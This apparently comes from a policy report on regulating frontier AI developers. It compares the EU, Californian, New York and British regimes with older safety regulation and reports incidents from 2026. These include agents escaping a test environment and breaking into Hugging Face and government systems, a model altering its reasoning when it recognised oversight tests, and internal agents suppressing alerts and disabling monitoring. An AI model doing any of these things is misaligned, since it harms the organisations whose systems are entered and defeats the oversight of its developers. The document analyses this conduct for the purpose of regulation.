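Resident inspectors are more independent than Boeing's unit members because the government hires, pays and reassigns them. The pressure on the unit member in the 2025 case would have been much less effective on a resident, whose salary did not depend on the company. But being independent does not make an inspector an expert. Boeing's engineers understood MCAS far better than the FAA did, while the residents at Davis-Besse looked at boric acid for years without knowing what it could do to steel. A regulator that uses residents needs specialists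 they can call, and one that delegates needs enough specialists of its own to question what the firm's engineers approve.

Delegation costs the government less, but the FAA's $1.8 billion figure is for replacing the entire system. The agency could take back only the few decisions on which many lives depend, as the 2020 act requires. A regulator can also charge most of its costs to the industry, as the NRC does. A crash or a long closure costs far more than either kind of oversight. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

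Both agencies had the power to stop dangerous work but hesitated to use it, because closing a plant or grounding a fleet is expensive and the evidence seemed uncertain. The FAA's production cap is a useful intermediate sanction. It limits the revenue of a company that the government would be reluctant to close, and the agency can tighten or relax it as quality changes. However, the cap does nothing about aircraft already in service, and a similar partial limit would not work for a reactor with a corroded lid, which has to shut down completely before anybody can repair it.

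## AI safety laws as of late 2026 and the bodies that enforce them

By late 2026 the European Union, California and New York had all passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's regulator has the widest powers, which include examining a model's inner workings and keeping it off the European market. The two American states mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Britain has a government institute that tests models, but no law requires companies to cooperate with it.

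The European law faced an early test in July 2026, when two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security testing, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and covers AI in fields from recruitment to medical devices. Its strictest duties for developers apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or rights. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

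The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the act's text from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists four duties for the developer of such a model:

- evaluate the model by current methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks of developing, selling or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the regulator without undue delay
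- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattacks.

Developers must also notify the regulator when they know they are building such a model. These duties have applied since August 2025. Lighter duties took effect at the same time for developers of all general-purpose models, who must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

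Most of this is management-system regulation. The act requires companies to find and reduce their risks but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A developer and the regulator could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree on whether the model is safe enough to sell. Brazil's technical standard for mining dams similarly set no minimum safety factor for liquefaction and let auditors choose one.

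In July 2026 the EU postponed the part of its AI Act that covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The delay did not change the duties for the most advanced models.

### A voluntary code for showing compliance

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties bind every developer. Article 55 lets a company rely on the code to show compliance until official technical standards are ready. A company that follows neither the code nor the standards must show the regulator that it complies by other adequate means.

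The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer should write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks it will accept, and send the regulator a report on each new model by the time the model goes on sale. The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, in place of "without undue delay". They range from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

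The code also calls for outside experts to evaluate the model in most cases, but the developer chooses them. The resulting documents resemble an offshore safety case, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the regulator to accept them.

Most of the relevant companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, which left it to show compliance in its own way. Companies and the regulator can use the code to see what a broad duty means in practice. New Zealand's underground coal mines lacked official guidance of this kind.

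### Access to models and documents

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. For the first year it could only talk to companies. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also make a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission still calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice and says it may use the new powers if these are not enough. This follows the order of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions.

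The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a company's documents do not show whether the company has complied, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. In both cases the office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators request a model's source code and its weights, the numbers it learned during training. They can also ask to inspect the computers that run the model and to change its internal state during testing. The request may cover every level of access that the company's own employees have.

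Evaluators can tell the company to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that could watch the tests might learn which behavior the regulator was looking for. Similarly, company staff at the Upper Big Branch coal mine warned miners underground whenever an inspector arrived.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and it can end the appointment if it later seriously doubts the expert's independence. The developer may object in writing but does not choose the expert. The European rules are stronger on this point than Brazil's rules for mining dams.

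The AI Office's powers over models do not explicitly include visits to a company's premises. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the office can enter premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems (products built on models), including those made by the company that trained the underlying model. The office might therefore be able to visit a developer to investigate its chatbot, but it is unclear how far the visit could extend to a model that the company uses only internally.

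### Fines and emergency orders

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a model developer at 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, ignores an order to correct a problem, refuses access to a model, or provides misleading information or none at all.

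Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the offense to act. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

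In urgent cases, the Commission can issue interim orders before it opens formal proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the market. It needs only initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. These procedural rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Other parts of the AI Act carry higher maximum fines. On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for that offense as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. That percentage is more than twice the maximum for a developer that neglects the systemic risks of its most powerful model.

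### The AI Office's staff

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The figures may come from different dates or count different groups, but either way only about a quarter to a third of the office works on the most advanced models.

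The think tank Pour Demain considers the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the size of the office's safety unit.

The office can draw on outside expertise. Its scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical help evaluating AI agents, although it calls its thinking on regulating agents preliminary. Outside help can make up for a shortage of testers, but the office still needs enough of its own staff to decide what to test and to defend its conclusions in court.

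### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the office, dates the requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026) reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

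More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. In the second, it asked about copyright and training data, and the recipients were companies that had not published the required summaries of their data and had not joined the office's informal talks. Mondaq applies the figure of 30 only to the second set. If that is right, most of the companies had to answer questions about paperwork and copyright rather than catastrophic risk.

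On the text of the law, the companies had to answer the letters, although they were titled "Simple request for information". The letters concerned AI models, and the European Commission's *Article 91* says that a model's developer "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Virkkunen had also told Parliament that replies to such requests would become mandatory in August. The act has a different rule for AI systems. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about a system, though the regulator can fine it for a misleading answer.

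An information request does not open formal proceedings for a fine. It gives the Commission evidence on which to decide whether to open them.

### Does the act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents before telling the public, an official said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Virkkunen met the scientific panel and then confirmed an inquiry into both companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first test of how the Commission enforces its AI rules.

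This is a difficult first case because lawyers disagree about whether the act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The models were in testing when they attacked other organizations, and the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a strict reading, a developer could let an unreleased model do serious harm without breaching any duty in Article 55.

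A Commission official took a middle position, telling the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for programmers, as an example.

Article 55 gives this position some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. That wording would have little purpose if the duty began only on release. But a company can answer that Article 55 applies only to models that already meet the act's definition. That answer is weaker for a model that the company already sells and is testing again. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release, so companies may well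 dispute the limits of that power too, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It was still collecting information late that month. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and urged the EU to develop the ability to verify those claims.

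### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Each of these large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

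Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law gives neither office the right to test a model and creates no inspectorate. An official who doubts a company's published plan would have to rely on documents, whistleblowers or ordinary legal investigation.

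SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only in certain circumstances. A model's break-in to another company's computers may not count if nobody is injured. However, SB 53 explicitly covers risks from internal use, whereas the European act's coverage of internal use is disputed.

A Californian developer, like a British offshore operator, breaks the law if it does not do what it promised in its own safety document. But no Californian official has to accept the document first, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. The National Academies committee identified this problem in management-system rules generally.

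### New York, Illinois and two California bills on auditing

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will apply from January 1, 2027. The legislature's first version, passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

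The final act is still stricter than California's in two ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can make rules and charge developers fees to fund its work. The attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

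Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits, starting in 2028. These audits could show whether a company follows its published plan. California's emergency office and attorney general have no routine way to check this. The value of the audits will depend largely on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone repeats part of their work, as the experiment in Gujarat showed.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with private checks on AI systems. SB 813, in its original form, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over harm the model caused. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and just as strong a reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed requiring auditors to enroll with the state before auditing AI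 systems and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

### The White House and the states

The federal government has no comparable statute for frontier developers. In September 2026 the White House and AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord, which creates no legal duty and carries no penalty of its own. A company that breaks a public promise could still face a claim under older federal law for deceiving consumers, but a regulator would have to prove the deception.

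President Trump has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court can strike one down and Congress can override one with a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarizes. The new Congress could still replace state rules with a national law, but it now seems less likely to remove them without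 a replacement.

### Britain's institute without a statute

The British government created what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. It grew out of a task force that had received £100 million in public money earlier that year. The institute's researchers test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and whether determined users can get around a model's safeguards. They have examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

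The companies gave this access voluntarily. The institute has no legal power to demand a model if a company refuses, or to order a delay in its release if tests reveal a serious danger. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but by late 2026 Britain had no frontier AI statute.

Voluntary testing may lead a company to share more, since the scientists cannot fine it, and lets the institute change its tests without waiting for Parliament. But it gives little protection against the companies that most need checking, because they can refuse.

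### Penalties and powers compared

| | Main duties | Who checks, and with what access | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers since August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattacks | AI Office, with about 40 people on AI safety; documents, source code, weights and employee-level access | Removal from the EU market; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
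| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; no right to test models | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
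| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | No regulator with legal powers | None |
| United Kingdom | No statutory duties for frontier developers | AI Security Institute, with the access companies agree to give | None |

The laws' fines differ far more than their duties. For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum fine for one violation would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeat offender would equal about 79 minutes.

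Suppose that this company could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a month of safety tests. By the deterrence formula, the maximum European fine outweighs that gain if the chance of detection and punishment is more than one in six. A single Californian penalty would not outweigh it even if the state caught the company every time. The state laws' financial penalties alone therefore give a company of this size little reason to delay a profitable release. The laws still have some deterrent effect, because penalties for several violations could add up and bad publicity might cost the company much more than the fine.

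Losing the European market would hurt the company most. If a quarter of its revenue came from the EU, a year without those sales would cost it $5 billion, more than eight times the largest fine. But the Commission may hesitate to take a widely used product away from European customers, much as aviation officials hesitated to ground the 737 MAX. Withdrawing the model from sale in Europe would also not stop the company from training it or using it internally in the United States.

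## Which lessons carry over to AI

Companies that train advanced AI models have much in common with the owners of dams, mines and refineries. Their engineers know far more about the product than any official does, and the companies can earn money sooner by testing it less. The worst harm that people fear from AI has not happened yet, so managers and regulators cannot judge from experience how likely it is. But AI differs from the older hazards in ways that make some remedies harder to copy and others easier.

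### How AI differs from a dam or a reactor

An engineer who checks a tailings dam can compare its safety factor with a minimum, usually 1.3. AI has no comparable figure. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that best practices for testing models for dangerous abilities did not yet exist. Whoever decides what counts as a pass for an AI model therefore has even more freedom than the auditors at Brumadinho had.

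The spillway at Toddbrook had the same fault for about fifty years, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months and change the surrounding software more often. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A review every five years, as in British offshore law, would be far too infrequent for AI.

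Software can also be copied. Closing a mine takes the miners out of danger, but withdrawing a model works only if the company controls every copy, which it no longer does once someone has stolen the weights or the company has published them. A regulator therefore has to act earlier than it would with a mine.

The small number of frontier AI developers makes regulation easier. Workplace inspectors can visit only a small share of their sites each year, but Schuett and colleagues counted only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could watch each of them continuously.

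Another difference is that an AI model may recognize a test without being warned, and behave differently during it. At Upper Big Branch, the miners had to be told that an inspector had arrived. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On one test of computer use, Astra acted against its developer's intentions in 3.4 percent of outcomes, down from 18.8 percent for an earlier model. But in tests of whether Astra could evade oversight, it began to recognize that it was being watched and altered its written explanations. A better score could mean that a model is safer, or only that it is better at recognizing tests.

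### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation start with broad, binding duties, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely oversee how companies meet them, and the state would urgently hire people able to provide that oversight. A developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and some officials might work permanently in its offices. More detailed rules would follow as good practice emerged.

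Schuett and colleagues base this on the assumptions that developers are best placed to invent safety measures, but that their commercial interests differ from the public's. They also assume that officials know too little to write good detailed rules but can judge whether a company's own measures are adequate. They say a more detailed approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong. They also admit that distrust of companies does not settle the choice between a broad duty and detailed rules, because a company that would abuse the first might also look for ways around the second.

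The plan could go wrong as regulation of New Zealand's coal mines did, when the government introduced a broad duty without the codes and inspectors to support it. Britain's offshore regulator, by contrast, had the specialists to challenge a safety case and the power to reject it. The plan seems sound if oversight starts at the same time as the duty, but a legislature can easily pass the duty and postpone the oversight. It could reduce this risk by funding the regulator in the same law and setting a deadline for the first detailed rules.

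### Audits with different levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to verify what developers claim about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, so readers would know how much confidence it deserves.

The auditor relies heavily on what it is given at the lower levels, but at the highest it can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which requires the auditor to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

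The main problem at Brumadinho was that TÜV SÜD chose a minimum safety factor that let the dam pass, and deeper access would not have solved it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria rather than merely confirm the company's. This is sensible for an independent auditor, but TÜV SÜD used the same freedom when it chose the safety factor.

The proposal therefore depends on its safeguards for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for new ways to pay auditors but do not settle on one in their main recommendations.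 Gujarat's experiment, in which a central fund paid the auditors, suggests that such an arrangement should be required from the start.

Some contributors to the audit proposal work for organizations that could do the auditing, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This gives them useful experience, but also a stake in the demand for audits.

### Permanent supervisors and insurers

Large banks already have continuous supervision, in which a permanent team of officials follows one company. The officials can request almost any document, question staff and investigate whatever worries them. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), suggests that AI supervisors should also be able to block, delay, change or reverse a model's release.

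This would be affordable. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. If five AI developers each had a team of 20, and each person cost $500,000 a year including computing, the total would be $50 million a year, or $10 million per developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $10 million in about four hours.

Permanent supervisors might see signs of danger without understanding them, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did. Critics said after the 2008 financial crisis that bank supervisors had made a different mistake, studying each bank closely but neglecting the risks that banks created together. Supervisors responded by examining the same problem at several banks at once. An AI regulator could do the same across AI companies, which would also help it notice when one company's standards were slipping.

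Insurance would need fewer officials. An insurer could inspect a developer, charge it more for poor safety and refuse to cover it if it did not improve. But the insurer pays for damage only up to the policy limit. If a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy covers $1 billion, a safety measure that halves the risk reduces the expected damage by $50 million a year but the insurer's expected payout by only $500,000. The insurer has no financial reason to demand the measure if enforcing it costs more than that. West Fertilizer's policy likewise covered only a tiny part of the damage.

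Brundage and colleagues treat insurance as a way to encourage audits. They want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for those risks. Combining insurance with these government measures seems more realistic than relying on insurers alone.

The four proposals differ in who holds power over the checker and over the company:

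| | Who would pay the checker | What the checker could see | Who could order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles with close oversight | The state, through taxes or fees | Safety cases and whatever the law lets officials demand | The regulator, if the law gives it that power |
| Graded audits | Often the audited company, unless a new payment system replaces this | More confidential information at each level | Nobody, unless a regulator acts on the audit |
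| Continuous supervision | Developers, through compulsory fees | Almost all documents, records and staff | The supervisor |
| Insurance | The developer, through its premiums | What the insurer demands before offering cover | Nobody, although the insurer can cancel the policy |

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have begun to try voluntary close oversight. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for making the arrangement worthwhile. Anthropic later gave six outside researchers the same access as employees, according to the opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026).

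OpenAI announced agreements with four research organizations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. OpenAI says evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on the task.

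OpenAI gives evaluators narrower access than Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the program did not fulfill Altman's promise.

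*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that six Apollo evaluators will work at OpenAI for four months and that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. That permission is better than what many auditors get, and it should let readers see where a favorable report rests on incomplete evidence. But Apollo has no legal power to stop a training run or a release, and OpenAI can end the arrangement or decline to renew it. A resident nuclear inspector, by contrast, has a legal right to enter the plant whether or not the owner likes the findings.

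### What could have caught the 2026 incidents earlier

Several of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running programs. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's models also got into Australian and Canadian government computer systems. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Each of these problems calls for a somewhat different check.

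California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the office alleged, the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court had decided the case by the end of November.

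A detailed rule could help here even before there is a science of AI safety. It could require independent security specialists to try to break out of a test environment before a company puts a dangerous model in it. Inspectors could then confirm that the company had fixed the flaws the specialists found. The specialists might still have missed the way out, since the agent exploited at least one previously unknown flaw during the attack. The rule should therefore also require someone with the authority to stop the test to watch it.

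California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If so, a duty to report precursor events might have given a regulator a reason to suspend such tests. A report due several days later cannot stop an attack already in progress, but it can help prevent the next one. The regulator would also need staff who understood the report and clear authority over unreleased models. Whether regulators have that authority is disputed even in Europe.

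The Korea Times says that Anthropic's four incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations run by an external partner. When two organizations run a test, each may assume that the other has checked the safeguards. Offshore operators use work permits to prevent similar misunderstandings. A permit for an AI test could name the systems an agent may enter, the person who confirmed that it cannot reach any others, and the person who can end the test. An inspector could compare the permit with the actual setup, since permits are useful only if people follow them, as Piper Alpha showed.

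According to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company could keep a separate record that its agents cannot change, and a supervisor could compare it with the alerts that staff received. At Upper Big Branch, a similar comparison between the official examination book and the company's production reports would have revealed hidden hazards to inspectors. An audit at a model's release would probably miss this kind of problem, because it arose in everyday use inside the company.

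The attacks also show a problem with requiring more tests. Testing a model's hacking skills can lead to a real attack, whereas inspecting a dam doesn't cause a flood. A law that requires dangerous tests should also set minimum conditions for running them safely.

### What the companies achieved without an order

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about the incidents, and outsiders learned a great deal as a result. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards and canceled the release of a model in September over safety concerns (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety*, 2026). These steps were costly and no regulator had ordered them, so they are evidence that a company's own caution can reduce risk.

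American authorities moved more slowly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. California announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued almost four months after the disclosure. The suit asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The attorney general refers to 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so an order to change OpenAI's practices would matter far more.

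But the companies acted mainly after their models had already broken into other people's systems. They also chose what to disclose, when to pause and when to resume. A cautious company may lose customers to one that keeps going, which is probably one reason executives at both companies proposed a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the companies' leaders cited their own voluntary pauses when they again called for tighter rules on November 30, so they evidently do not regard such pauses as enough.

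Voluntary disclosure also carries a legal risk. The attorney general's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring prompt reports, punishing concealment heavily and treating faults more leniently when a company finds and fixes them itself. The company should still be liable for serious negligence, because otherwise it could escape responsibility by reporting the harm.

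### Objections to inspecting AI companies

Detailed rules written early may lock in the wrong measure. Developers have long monitored the written reasoning that models produce as they work. A law that treated harmless-looking reasoning as proof of safety would now look unwise, because Astra changed its explanations when it was observed. Schuett and colleagues give another example. For years, companies taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on human ratings, but later research suggested that changing the models' internal representations of harmful behavior may work better.

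This is a strong argument against writing today's safety techniques into law, but a much weaker one against rules on isolating tests, keeping records or reporting incidents, which would still be useful if the techniques changed. Schuett and colleagues themselves think rules could already be specific about some duties, such as which information about a model a company must report.

Skilled inspectors will be hard to find, partly because private companies can pay more, as American pipeline and offshore regulators discovered. Higher pay would solve only part of the problem, because even leading specialists struggle to understand groups of AI agents. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than people,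 and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

A regulator should therefore not promise that its inspectors can certify a model as safe. But inspectors can check whether a test environment is isolated, or whether managers responded to a warning, without understanding everything about the model. Some of the failures at Pike River and Texas City were just as basic. The shortage of skilled inspectors is also a reason to start hiring early, since new mine inspectors took about two years to train and AI inspectors may take as long.

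Compliance may also take time away from safety work. A developer's best safety researchers could end up writing documents for officials, and managers might assume that no more safety work is needed once officials approve a document. Some British offshore companies made the same complaint about safety cases. Inspectors can limit the burden by asking for records that the company already uses and by testing safeguards directly. Some burden would remain, and nobody has measured whether the benefit outweighs it for AI.

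The comparison with nuclear power is the easiest to overstate. Reactors stay in one place, change slowly and obey well-understood physics. Engineers also have an agreed way to estimate the chance of core damage, and AI has no such measure. According to Schuett and colleagues, American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later became more principle-based, the reverse of the order they propose for AI. Banking may be a better model for day-to-day supervision, because officials mostly examine records and decisions rather than machinery. The nuclear example is still useful because its inspectors have a right of access and do not depend on the company for a salary, and both conditions can apply to software.

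Some critics also suspect the motives of the companies that ask for regulation. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine but that commercial interests are also a major factor. Large American developers face cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, that publish their models' weights. Strict rules could hurt those competitors more than the large developers. Legislators can respond by exempting small firms and not letting the largest ones write the rules.

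Competitors also limit what inspection can achieve. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that the best models with published weights were just over four months behind the leading closed ones. If that is right, inspecting a few American companies would cover the most capable models, but similar abilities could soon appear in models with published weights, which no inspector can withdraw. A regulator could use those months to learn what the new abilities make possible and to warn the organizations most exposed to them.
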